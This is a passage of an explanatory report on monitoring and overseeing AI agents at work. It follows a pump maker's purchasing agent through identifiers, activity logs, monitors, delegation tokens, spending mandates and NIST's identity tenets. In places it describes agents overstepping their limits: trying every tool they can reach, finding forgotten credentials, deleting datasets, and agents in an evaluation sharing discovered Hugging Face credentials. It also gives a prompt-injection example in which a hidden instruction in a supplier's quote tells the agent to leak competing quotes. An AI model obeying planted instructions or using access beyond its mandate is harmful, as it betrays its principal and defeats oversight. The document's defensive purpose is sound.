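# Monitoring and Oversight of AI Agents in Workplaces and the Economy

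## What AI agents do in the economy and who needs to see it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through tools, with limited supervision, to reach a goal. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as web browsers, databases, email accounts and payment services. If a buyer asks which supplier sells the cheapest ball bearings, a chatbot returns text that the buyer may act on or ignore, while an agent with access to a purchasing account can order the bearings itself. Firms use agents to write and run code, answer customers, gather research, update sales records, fill in forms and buy things.

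Monitoring means collecting and examining information about what agents do. Oversight is monitoring plus the authority and practical ability to correct, stop or sanction. Monitoring can easily happen without oversight. A manager who gets a daily list of everything an agent has bought, but who cannot cancel an order or change the agent's limits, is monitoring the agent but not overseeing it. An administrator who can switch the agent off but never learns what it bought can't oversee it well either.

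A 200-person firm that assembles pumps might use a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, asks suppliers' agents for quotes, places orders of up to $5,000 each and emails staff about upcoming deliveries. These tasks are ordinary, but almost every one affects someone who would want to know about it, and those people would want different information.

### Agents, instances and the parties around them

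Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an agent, and most now treat agency as a matter of degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) rates a system as more agentic the more it acts on the world directly, pursues long-term goals, and works without human intervention or instructions on how to do the task. An image classifier has very little agency. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades autonomy by the user's role, on a five-step scale: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. A single product can cover several steps. The pump maker's staff are observers for a $300 order and would be approvers for an $8,000 order, if the firm lets the agent propose orders that large.

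The more useful unit for oversight is often the agent instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own principal, tools, memory and history. Two firms may license the same purchasing agent but give it different permissions, and it may then behave quite differently at each. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) counts every copy as a separate instance, along with every sub-agent that an agent starts for part of a task, even one that runs for only a few seconds. Investigators need this distinction because if a hijacked copy placed a bad order, suspending that copy is a proportionate response, whereas suspending the whole product line probably isn't. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing records are too coarse for this. Documentation describes a system in general, and user accounts distinguish between customers but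 not between the agents that one customer runs.

Any instance of an agent involves several parties. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its tools and permissions. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, human or machine. Bystanders have no dealings with the agent but are affected by it. Public authorities enforce the rules that apply to all of them.

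| Party | In the purchasing example | Needs to know | Sees by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that sells and hosts the agent | How the agent fails in real use, and whether customers misuse it | Inputs and outputs, if it hosts the agent; little if customers run it themselves |
| Deployer | The pump maker, through its IT and purchasing staff | What the agent can reach and what it did | Its own systems' records, plus whatever the product displays |
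| Principal | The pump maker again | Whether the orders serve its interests and respect its limits | Results: goods, invoices, emails |
| Counterparty | Suppliers and their agents; staff who get the emails | Whether it is dealing with an agent, whose, and with what authority | Only the messages and requests that reach it |
| Bystander | A haulier's driver whose shifts follow the orders | That an agent played a part, and where to complain | Usually nothing |
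| Public authority | A competition or consumer regulator | Patterns across many firms, and evidence after a harm | Nothing, until someone reports or the law compels disclosure |

The deployer and the principal are the same here because the firm runs the agent for itself. If a bank offers an agent to its customers, however, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal. Chan and colleagues instead use "deployer" to mean the company that operates an agent and serves it to users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. "Host" is a clearer word for that role.

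The host can in principle read every input and output, although it may choose not to store them out of respect for its customers' privacy. But it doesn't know that the pump maker quarrelled with a supplier last spring, or that bearings ordered in August are always for the same large customer. The pump maker knows all that but can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. The platform and the customer jointly produce the agent, and neither fully sees what the other contributed. A website or supplier sees less than either of them. Chan, in an essay also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, notes that a third party may not even know it is dealing with an agent.

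### How many firms use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents, a stage beyond experiments and pilots. That share was up from 27 percent a year earlier, while among smaller organisations it stayed at 22 percent.

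Agent use is less common within any single function. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, an article in the trade publication IDM, gives the shares of all the survey's respondents who reported scaling agents: 12 percent in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering, and 5 percent in supply chain or inventory management, the function closest to purchasing. The pump maker would therefore be an early adopter, but not an oddity.

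These figures rely on respondents' descriptions of their own employers, and a company counts once whether it runs three agents or thirty thousand. The survey doesn't measure how much money passes through agents or how much freedom they have. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it an interest in reporting growth, although it reported flat figures for smaller firms. About 6 percent of respondents credit AI with at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating earnings and call its value significant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that this group was much more likely than the rest to be working to counter unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. Because the survey was taken at one moment, we can't tell from it whether good risk management helps firms profit from AI or whether firms that use more AI simply run into more such actions.

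### Three ways to see what an agent does

Chan and colleagues call the missing information "visibility", meaning knowledge of where, why and how people use agents, and of who uses them. They argue that tests before release cannot provide it, because users and deployers later add tools, instructions and "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model work through a task in many steps. They also list reasons for wanting visibility that apply less to chatbots. An agent can take several consequential actions before any human notices. It can start sub-agents, which may keep running after someone stops the first agent. Many agents built on one model may share the same weakness. The paper proposes three measures.

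An agent identifier marks an output as the work of an agent. The mark could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular instance or only shows that some agent was involved. Chan and colleagues propose that an identifier could link to an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's tools, permissions, test results and the people answerable for it. If several people reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card, then ask the host to investigate the agent or shut it down.

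Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever looks wrong. Because agents act so quickly, software has to do most of this. The monitor does not have to store anything. For example, a filter can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation, which matters to businesses that guard confidential material. Real-time monitoring works well for clear rules, such as a spending cap, a forbidden tool or a ban on sending out customer data. It works less well when the harm comes from the combined actions of many agents. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a market. To detect this, the monitor would have to combine information from many agents, which would require identifiers.

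An activity log is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and results. People mainly use it after the agent has acted, sometimes long after. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and rates their performance. A bias in such an agent could take years to show, and might appear only when someone compares many companies. Logs may therefore have to be kept after the agents they describe are retired. It also helps if more than one party keeps logs, because the host's log shows how a tool changed the agent's behaviour and the tool provider's log shows what the agent did to the tool.

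The main weakness of all three measures is that they depend on the host. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware can avoid all of them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large deployments, and Chan adds that a bank could demand a digital signature from any agent that wants access. Both ideas would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They would also increase the risk of misuse. An agent's records are largely records of its principal, so whoever holds them could spy on people, and a service that admits only approved agents could lock customers into products that serve them badly. Chan and colleagues would scale data collection to the risk of the activity, and they ask for further study before anyone adopts the measures. That caution seems right, because their case rests on analogies with the supervision of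 employees, company managers and financial traders, which don't show how often a monitor would catch a bad order.

Later work filled in the technical details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator watch or restrict one program without affecting the others. By 2026, identifiers and communication standards were the most developed parts of this infrastructure, while most tools for detecting and repairing harm still worked only inside one company's systems. Researchers were now also calling for institutions, including reputation systems, mediation, ways for agents to make contracts, market rules that allow for AI participants, and sanctions for unacceptable conduct. Chan had acknowledged in 2024 that information reduces risk only if someone has a working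 process for acting on it. A supplier can use an identifier to find out which agent broke an agreement, but deterring breaches also requires a penalty, whether from a court, a marketplace operator or a damaged reputation.

### What developers disclose

Firms choosing an agent and regulators looking into one have to start from what its developer publishes. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of deployed agents and found ample information about capabilities but little about safety. Staufer and colleagues rebuilt the database with stricter inclusion criteria and a cutoff of 31 December 2025.

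The researchers began with 95 candidates, which they found by running research queries through language models and then checked against other lists. To count as an agent, a product had to act with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. To be included, it also needed evidence of impact, such as 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be public, usable without programming skill and general in purpose. Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business workflows. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each from public material and correspondence, but ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the thirty offered substantive comments.

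Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across the 30 agents. The share of entries without information was 66 percent for business platforms, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat applications. For 25 agents the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) that covered the agent and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine developers' entries reported capability benchmarks. Only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

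An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may still have run tests, and a large customer may well obtain unpublished documents under contract. A firm of 200 people has less bargaining power, and suppliers and bystanders have none, so they can see little beyond what is public.

Users get somewhat better information about what an agent is doing at a given moment. Ten of the thirty products show the agent's reasoning and a detailed trace of its actions, and six more summarise the reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify customers when they reach a limit. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, while four document no way to do so even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

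Counterparties, the people and websites that agents deal with, have the least visibility. Twenty-one of the thirty agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven publish stable technical details that websites can use to recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or office connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

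Some developers defend the lack of disclosure. Perplexity, whose Comet browser carries out tasks on websites for its users, argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant, and so need not obey the file that tells automated crawlers to keep out of a website. The argument has some merit, since a shop does not ask a customer's secretary for credentials. But an agent can visit websites far faster than a person can, and a website that cannot tell agents from people cannot set different terms for them. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

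### One order, step by step

Suppose the pump maker's stock of one bearing falls below 200 and its agent asks three suppliers' agents for prices. Each supplier wants to know that the request comes from the pump maker's agent and not an impersonator, and the pump maker wants to know that the quotes come from the suppliers' agents. One solution is to give each agent credentials it can present to identify itself.

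The best quote is $4,600 for 400 bearings, which is within the agent's spending limit. If the ordering system enforces this limit, it blocks an order for $5,200 before any harm occurs, whatever the agent's reasoning. But the limit applies to each order separately, so the agent could still spend $46,000 in one day by placing ten orders of $4,600. The firm would do better with a fuller mandate, meaning a recorded grant of authority that states what the agent may do, for whom, until when and within which limits, including a daily total.

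Meanwhile, the activity log records the stock reading, the three quotes, the order and the email to the warehouse. If it recorded only the order, nobody could later tell whether the agent had compared prices properly or obeyed an instruction that a supplier had hidden in its quote. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone other than its principal.

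Before the order goes out, a monitor checks it. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines an agent's activity and raises alerts or blocks actions. Here it detects that the agent bought the same bearings yesterday. The stock database does not count goods in transit, so it still lists the bearings as out of stock. The monitor holds the new order and escalates it, meaning it passes the decision to a person, in this case the purchasing manager. She will spot the duplicate in seconds if the alert shows both orders side by side, but she may well approve it if the alert shows only the new order and is her fortieth of the morning.

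If she does, the firm can put things right by cancelling the order before the supplier ships it. After that, the firm has to send 400 bearings back and may have to pay a restocking fee, and the warehouse has already cleared the shelf space that the agent requested by email.

Contracts and liability law determine whether the firm, the developer or the supplier bears the cost of the duplicate order. Unless one of them changes something, the agent will order twice again the next time a delivery is slow. The firm can lower the agent's limit or connect it to the delivery schedule, the developer can make the agent check for open orders, and the supplier can refuse repeat orders that no human has confirmed.

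## Establishing which agent acted and on whose authority

When the pump maker's order for 400 bearings reaches the supplier, the supplier must decide whether to ship them. If the order turns out to be a duplicate or a fraud, the two firms will argue about who pays. To settle either question, they need to know which agent instance placed the order, which company or person it acted for, what that principal allowed it to do, and what anyone trustworthy has certified about it.

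A business can easily know one of these things without the others. The supplier may be certain that it is dealing with the pump maker's agent but not know whether the agent is allowed to spend $4,600. Or it may have proof that the firm authorised the purchase but be unable to tell which of the firm's nine running copies made it, so nobody knows which copy to suspend. Passwords hide these gaps because a service that receives a working password usually treats whatever follows as done and approved by the password's owner.

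### Identifiers and the people behind them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that an agent ID, which identifies one instance, could also carry certificates about it. Existing identifiers do part of this job. A login token identifies an agent's account to a service, but it works only at that service, so it can't show that the instance now ordering bearings from one supplier cheated another last week. Internet addresses are even less reliable because they change and several users may share one.

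Identity binding connects the agent to someone a court can reach. It involves first checking the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to the agent or to particular actions. Cars work in much the same way, with a number plate that anyone can read and a registry that connects it to a driver. The link between agent and owner need not be public either. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers disclose a subscriber's identity in a criminal investigation. A supplier that gives the pump maker 30 days to pay will want the company's legal name, while a discussion forum may only need to know that a real person is answerable for the agent.

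Binding matters most where one person can gain by pretending to be many. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a man who generated music synthetically, set up many fake accounts to stream it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Accounts tied to verified people would have made the fraud much harder.

It is less clear which of an agent's actions to link to a legal identity. Nobody is likely to link every mouse click, and a purchase is a more natural unit because that is what the parties will dispute. People can also break the link by stripping identifying data from a file or, sometimes, by removing a watermark, so important links should be stored in a record that the agent's user does not control.

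### What a certificate is worth

A certificate is a claim about an agent that a counterparty can check. It might list the agent's tools, describe how often a person reviews its actions, or confirm that it deletes confidential material after use. A pump maker might want that last assurance before showing a supplier's agent the drawings for a new pump. Browsers already use certificates to confirm who controls a website's address.

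Good conduct, however, is harder to verify than an address. The company TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence from 2009 that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Economists call this adverse selection. A seal that is easy to get appeals most to those who have trouble earning trust in other ways. Certificates for agents could have the same problem if the developer pays the certifier and nobody inspects the certifier.

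Certificates can also go out of date. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. An agent certified in March may have a new model and two more tools by June. Certificates are therefore most useful for facts that someone can easily recheck, such as the agent's list of tools. No one currently knows how to guarantee that an agent will never break a given rule, so a certificate promising this would mislead people.

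Sometimes a counterparty can check the work instead of the agent. A customer who buys software from a coding agent can test the software, and a supplier of bearings can ask for payment in advance.

### How a principal delegates authority

Websites have had a way to delegate access for years. When a traveller lets an online calendar read her airline bookings, the airline issues the calendar a token, a piece of data that permits limited access, so she doesn't have to share her password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. An extension called OpenID Connect lets an identity provider, such as the service behind a "sign in with" button, confirm who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both to AI agents.

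1. The purchasing manager logs in to the firm's identity provider, which issues an ID token containing information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token then identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The agent's vendor could do this automatically when she creates it.
3. She signs a delegation token. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a supplier can check whether she has withdrawn it. It also contains a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint.
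4. The agent presents the tokens to the supplier's ordering system along with its order.
5. The supplier's system checks her signature, compares the fingerprints, asks the identity provider whether the tokens are genuine and current, and compares the order with the permission. If everything matches, it accepts the order.
6. The manager revokes the delegation when the job is over or something looks wrong. The agent still holds the token, but a supplier that checks its status will refuse the next order.

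The fingerprints in step 3 prevent someone from taking the manager's permission and attaching it to a different agent. A token expires even if everyone forgets about the agent. Revoking it takes effect immediately, but only with suppliers that check whether it has been revoked. A supplier that checks only the signature and expiry date would keep accepting a revoked token until it expired.

The scheme also gives the service a record of the agent's limits, which an instruction typed into the agent does not provide. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but not video. It logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials and is treated as a fully capable physician. The agent then produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's assessment, which was recorded on video. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have referred the video to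 a person for review.

### The purchasing agent's mandate

How useful a delegation token is depends on the permission it contains. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a webinar in which Marie Eichholtzer, a senior digital specialist at the World Bank, listed what every grant of authority should record. The fields she listed suit the purchasing agent well.

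| Field | Entry in the purchasing agent's mandate |
|---|---|
| Principal | The pump maker, by registered name and company number |
| Grantor | The purchasing manager, whom the directors allow to commit up to $50,000 a month |
| Actor | One agent instance, by its ID |
| Permitted acts | Read stock levels and open orders; request quotes; order listed parts from approved suppliers; email the warehouse |
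| Limits | $10,000 a day in total, including anything its sub-agents spend |
| Individual or joint action | Alone up to $5,000 an order; above that, only with the manager's signature |
| Validity and status | 30 days; suppliers can check at a stated address whether the firm has withdrawn it |
| Further delegation | Sub-agents may collect quotes but may not order |

Ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted data and tools without judging what the agent is thinking. South and colleagues call such lists "resource scoping" and recommend them as the foundation because a program can apply them the same way every time. "Task scoping" describes the job, such as "keep us supplied with bearings at a sensible price". People find that easier to write, but no access-control system can decide what price is sensible.

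South and colleagues propose a compromise in which a language model translates written instructions into rules. For example, a manager writes that the agent should never buy from a supplier the firm has quarrelled with. The model turns this into a list of approved company numbers, which she corrects and approves before it takes effect. The weak point is her review, because she may not notice an error in the list if the supplier also trades under a second name. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to later research.

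The agent should not show the whole mandate to everyone, either. A supplier that knows about the $5,000 limit has little reason to quote $4,600. South and colleagues describe an alternative credential, based on the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for verifiable credentials, that lets the holder disclose only the claims a transaction requires. These credentials don't depend on a single identity provider, but developers have to do extra work to add the expiry and revocation functions that OpenID Connect already has.

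### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the purchasing agent starts three sub-agents, each to ask one supplier for a quote. The easiest way to give them access is to share the parent's credential. All three could then place orders, and the supplier's records would show one agent instead of four.

Under the mandate above, each sub-agent would instead get its own ID and a narrower credential. The credential would let it send a request to one supplier and read the reply, and would expire after an hour. The ID would link to the sub-agent's parent, the purchasing agent, so an investigator could trace a leaked quote from the sub-agent through the purchasing agent to the manager. Security engineers say authority should be "attenuated" at every handover, meaning an agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but never more. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National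 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, whose developers are looking at how to carry this information along a chain of humans and agents.

Spending limits need particular care because they aren't automatically divided among sub-agents. If the firm did let sub-agents buy, and each of the three inherited the parent's $10,000 daily limit, the firm could lose $30,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its permission. All the agents have to draw on a single shared limit.

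Even then, two orders can together exceed the daily limit if the system checks both before it records either. For example, if $6,000 of the limit remains and two instances each ask to spend $4,600 at the same moment, both requests could pass. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes to prevent this by reserving the money in one indivisible step and only then issuing a single-use credential. The system would set aside $4,600 for whichever request it handled first and refuse the other, because only $1,400 would be left.

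### Mandates for a single payment

Payment companies have applied the same idea to individual purchases. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in signed mandates and uses a hash to tie each mandate to the contents of the transaction. If the pump maker signs for 400 bearings at $4,600 and someone changes the price to $4,900, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail. The protocol also returns receipts. OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe have a separate standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that authenticates agents to merchants.

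A signed mandate can still cause trouble if it is presented twice, because each copy is genuine and the signature won't reveal the reuse. Researchers have therefore proposed changing Google's protocol so that a mandate expires on first use, and adding a check that it belongs to the current context. This would stop a thief or a faulty program from charging the pump maker again for the same purchase. But it would not have stopped the pump maker's duplicate order, because the agent made a new decision to buy and would have obtained a new, valid mandate.

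Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, said that credit card rules are, for now, the source of consumers' legal protection when an agent makes a fraudulent online purchase. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove objected that a card isn't strongly tied to a person's identity, and proposed linking a biometric to the account. That would give better evidence of who owns the account, but a biometric recorded earlier doesn't show that the owner wanted what the agent later bought.

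### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task needs. Security staff have recommended this for decades but often not done it themselves, because broad permissions save time. Agents make this shortcut riskier. A clerk with unnecessary access to the payroll database will probably never open it, but an agent that gets stuck may try everything it can access. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets, and that even a restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, adds that agents work at greater scale and speed than people, so they can do more damage with each excess permission.

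Least privilege also limits the harm from the confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker without access tricks a program that has it, usually through prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's quote for the pump maker's agent to forward the competing quotes to an outside address. The agent has a valid ID and permission to read quotes and send email. If it obeys, every identity check succeeds because the agent is using its own credentials, even though the attacker is exploiting its authority.

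Developers try to train models to ignore such instructions, but few security specialists would rely on that alone. NIST asked for public comments on securing agents in early 2026, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in the responses that prompt injection is the most serious threat. Some respondents cited attacks that were adapted to the defences they faced and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one layer of enforcement that follows fixed rules and sits outside the model.

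In the pump maker's case, the mail system would provide that layer. The mandate lets the agent email the warehouse and request quotes from suppliers, so the mail system should block the agent from forwarding one supplier's quote to any outside address, however persuasive the hidden sentence was. The same defence does less against a trick that stays within the mandate. If a quote persuades the agent to pay an approved supplier $4,900 for $4,600 worth of bearings, the payment breaks no rule in the table. The daily limit caps the loss, but somebody has to notice that the price is too high.

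### NIST's design tenets

In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, Harold Booth and three co-authors set out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. The tenets grew out of a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which NIST asked basic questions such as how agents differ from other software and how a firm might identify them. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses.

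Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten requirements. Each agent must have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. So the pump maker's agent may not log in as the purchasing manager. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, which rules out a permanent key to the supplier's ordering system. People take part in higher-stakes decisions, as the manager does for orders above $5,000. The agent's permissions stay separate from its decisions, so it can ask to place an $8,000 order but cannot raise its own limit. Finally, the system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

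NIST wants firms to combine delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and fixed rules for access decisions, because it doesn't expect any one of these measures to stop a confused-deputy attack on its own. How strictly a firm applies them would depend on the risk of the agent's transactions, where the agent runs, and which tools and data it can reach.

NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its August post suggests where some of the gaps are. Firms can already issue short-lived, narrow credentials to agents they run themselves. They have much less control over a customer's agent, especially if the customer has given it a password, because they may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless login, is looking at credentials for agents that stay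 tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. No standard settles how often an agent should ask for approval, and users who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members maintain OpenID Connect, told NIST that identity systems cannot yet give answers as detailed as agents and their users expect.

Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, said at a conference that some engineers want to close the gaps by extending existing standards, while a smaller group wants to replace them. Extending the standards would let firms keep using software they already own. But existing standards mostly establish that a known program may use a known service, and an agent chooses its services as it works.

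### Showing outsiders that an agent is an agent

Websites often have no contract with an agent's owner, and many rely on robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to keep out but can't block them. Its rules identify programs by the names they give themselves, so a site can ask every copy of the crawler GPTBot to stay out but can't admit one customer's agent and refuse another's. Perplexity denies that the file binds Comet, and a rule against named agents wouldn't match the products in Staufer and colleagues' index that present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

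A signature is harder to fake than a name. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signing agents' requests, called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to confirm that the request came from that operator. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. The signature doesn't show which customer sent the agent or what the customer has permitted, so the bearing supplier could confirm that a request came from OpenAI's agent but would still need a delegation token to connect it to the pump maker.

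Honest agents would identify themselves more readily if they benefited from it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that services offer separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher request limits. It adds that the time to introduce these channels may be limited, because agents will have less reason to switch once they are good at using human websites.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to send an assistant

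Amazon sued Perplexity over the Comet browser in November 2025. The central issue is whether an agent that shops for a customer must identify itself to the store as an agent.

Perplexity defends Comet's shopping with the same comparison to a human assistant, arguing that the agent uses the customer's account, follows the customer's instructions and spends the customer's money. There is also a commercial worry that a shop that can recognise agents can turn them away. Amazon has a motive to do so because it earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore.

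Amazon argues that an agent needs the shop's permission as well as the customer's. Food delivery services and other companies that buy on a customer's behalf usually do so openly, and the businesses they buy from can decline to take part. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser removes that choice. It also makes errors harder to investigate, because the shop's records will attribute the agent's mistaken purchase to the customer.

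A delegation token would prove that the customer authorised the agent, which neither side seriously disputes, but it would not settle whether the shop must accept the agent. The case for identification seems strongest when an agent logs in to an account or pays, since those actions can cost somebody money and lead to disputes. It is weaker when an agent only reads a public page. If shops usually exclude agents that identify themselves, developers will keep disguising their agents. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore work better alongside some limit on a dominant shop's freedom to refuse them.

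### What public identity systems can establish

Governments face the same problem when an agent applies for a permit or renews a licence on someone's behalf. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov already renews trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's Diia.AI lets citizens request income certificates through a chat. Biometric Update reports that at the World Bank's webinar on 11 November 2026, Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems provide the information a government service should request first.

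Countries are best at confirming the identity of the person who approves an action. One assessment rates this ability as "strong" because national ID systems do it well. It rates the ability to establish on whose behalf an agent acts as "partial". It rates the ability to prove that a person may represent a company as "weak", and this proof often rests on administrative records alone. The means of confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority are "to be built".

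The "weak" rating undermines the purchasing example because the delegation token proves only that the purchasing manager authorised the agent, not that the pump maker authorised the manager. A dismissed employee whose login still works could sign a mandate that passes every cryptographic check.

A service can check a grant of authority against its own records, look it up in an authoritative register, or accept a digitally signed document that the agent presents. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations uses a register, which services consult in real time to see whether one person may act for another person or for an organisation. A service can verify a signed document without a connection, but while offline it can't learn that the principal has since withdrawn the authority. Such documents therefore suit small or reversible transactions, or need to expire quickly.

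The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, set up a focus group on the subject in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. The group prepares material for standards bodies but can't issue binding standards itself. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs it, wants to avoid repeating the problems of digital identity for humans, where countries built systems that still work poorly across borders. The World Bank advises governments not to wait, and to pilot one transaction from granting the agent authority to withdrawing it. That seems a good test, because a pilot that ended when the agent succeeded would never test whether its authority can be withdrawn.

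### Theft, anonymity and gatekeepers

A thief who steals an agent's credential can do everything the credential allows, and the records will attribute those actions to the victim's agent. NIST reports that developers often give agents long-lived keys because it is the fastest way to get them working, then leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kantara adds that an agent's identity can remain active after the agent is retired. If the pump maker retires its purchasing agent in May and forgets to cancel the credentials, they may still give access to the supplier's system in December.

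Agents can also steal credentials. During the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. Short-lived credentials would reduce the opportunity for this kind of theft. Proof of possession would too, because it requires the agent to show with each request that it holds a secret key, which makes a copied token useless by itself. Neither measure helps if the intruder controls the machine that stores the key.

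An attacker can misuse an identifier without stealing anything. If someone learns that a certain ID belongs to the pump maker's purchasing agent and that the agent reads one supplier's catalogue every morning, the catalogue becomes a good place to plant instructions for the agent.

The loss of anonymity is harder to solve through engineering. An ID that lets investigators link frauds at different suppliers also lets shops link a customer's purchases. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that weaker anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers, and concludes that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. One compromise is to give each counterparty a different identifier and let an intermediary link them in response to a legal request. The customer then has to trust the intermediary, which would hold a collection of data that others would very much want.

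That intermediary may well be a large technology company. Platforms are the most likely route to widespread identity binding because people already log in to many other services with, for example, a Google account. If people rely on platforms for convenience, these companies could end up controlling which agents can do business. Verifiable credentials reduce dependence on any single provider, and public registers could give small developers another way to enter the market, but both require more work than a sign-in button.

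Agent IDs will bring uneven benefits until most counterparties can read the same credentials, but a spending limit protects the pump maker even if no other company has adopted one. It makes sense for a firm of this size to start with the measures it can enforce alone: a separate login for each agent, permissions that expire, and a daily spending limit enforced outside the agent. Its smaller suppliers may go on taking orders by ordinary email, with no way to check a token, so they will have to telephone the purchasing manager to confirm a large or unusual order.

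## Recording agents' actions and detecting misconduct

When a supplier calls to confirm an unusual order, the purchasing manager needs to find out what her agent did and why. A record made at the time by ordinary software is more reliable than the agent's own account, because a language model generates a new explanation each time it is asked and can get its own history wrong. Monitors also depend on such records and can't detect misconduct that the records leave out.

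### What a log entry contains

If a manager approves a duplicate order for 400 bearings even though a monitor has held it, a good log entry would let an outsider reconstruct the order, the hold and the approval a year later.

| Field | Entry for the duplicate order | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | 14 May, 10:42:07; entry 3,118 | Puts events in order and exposes a missing entry |
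| Agent instance | Purchasing agent, copy 4 of 9, started by the purchasing manager | Identifies the copy to suspend |
| Software | Model version, version of the written instructions, list of tools | Shows whether an update came before the error |
| Mandate | Mandate 27, valid to 31 May; $10,000 of the daily limit unspent | Establishes what the agent was allowed to do |
| Trigger | Warehouse database reading: 180 bearings in stock | Explains why the agent acted |
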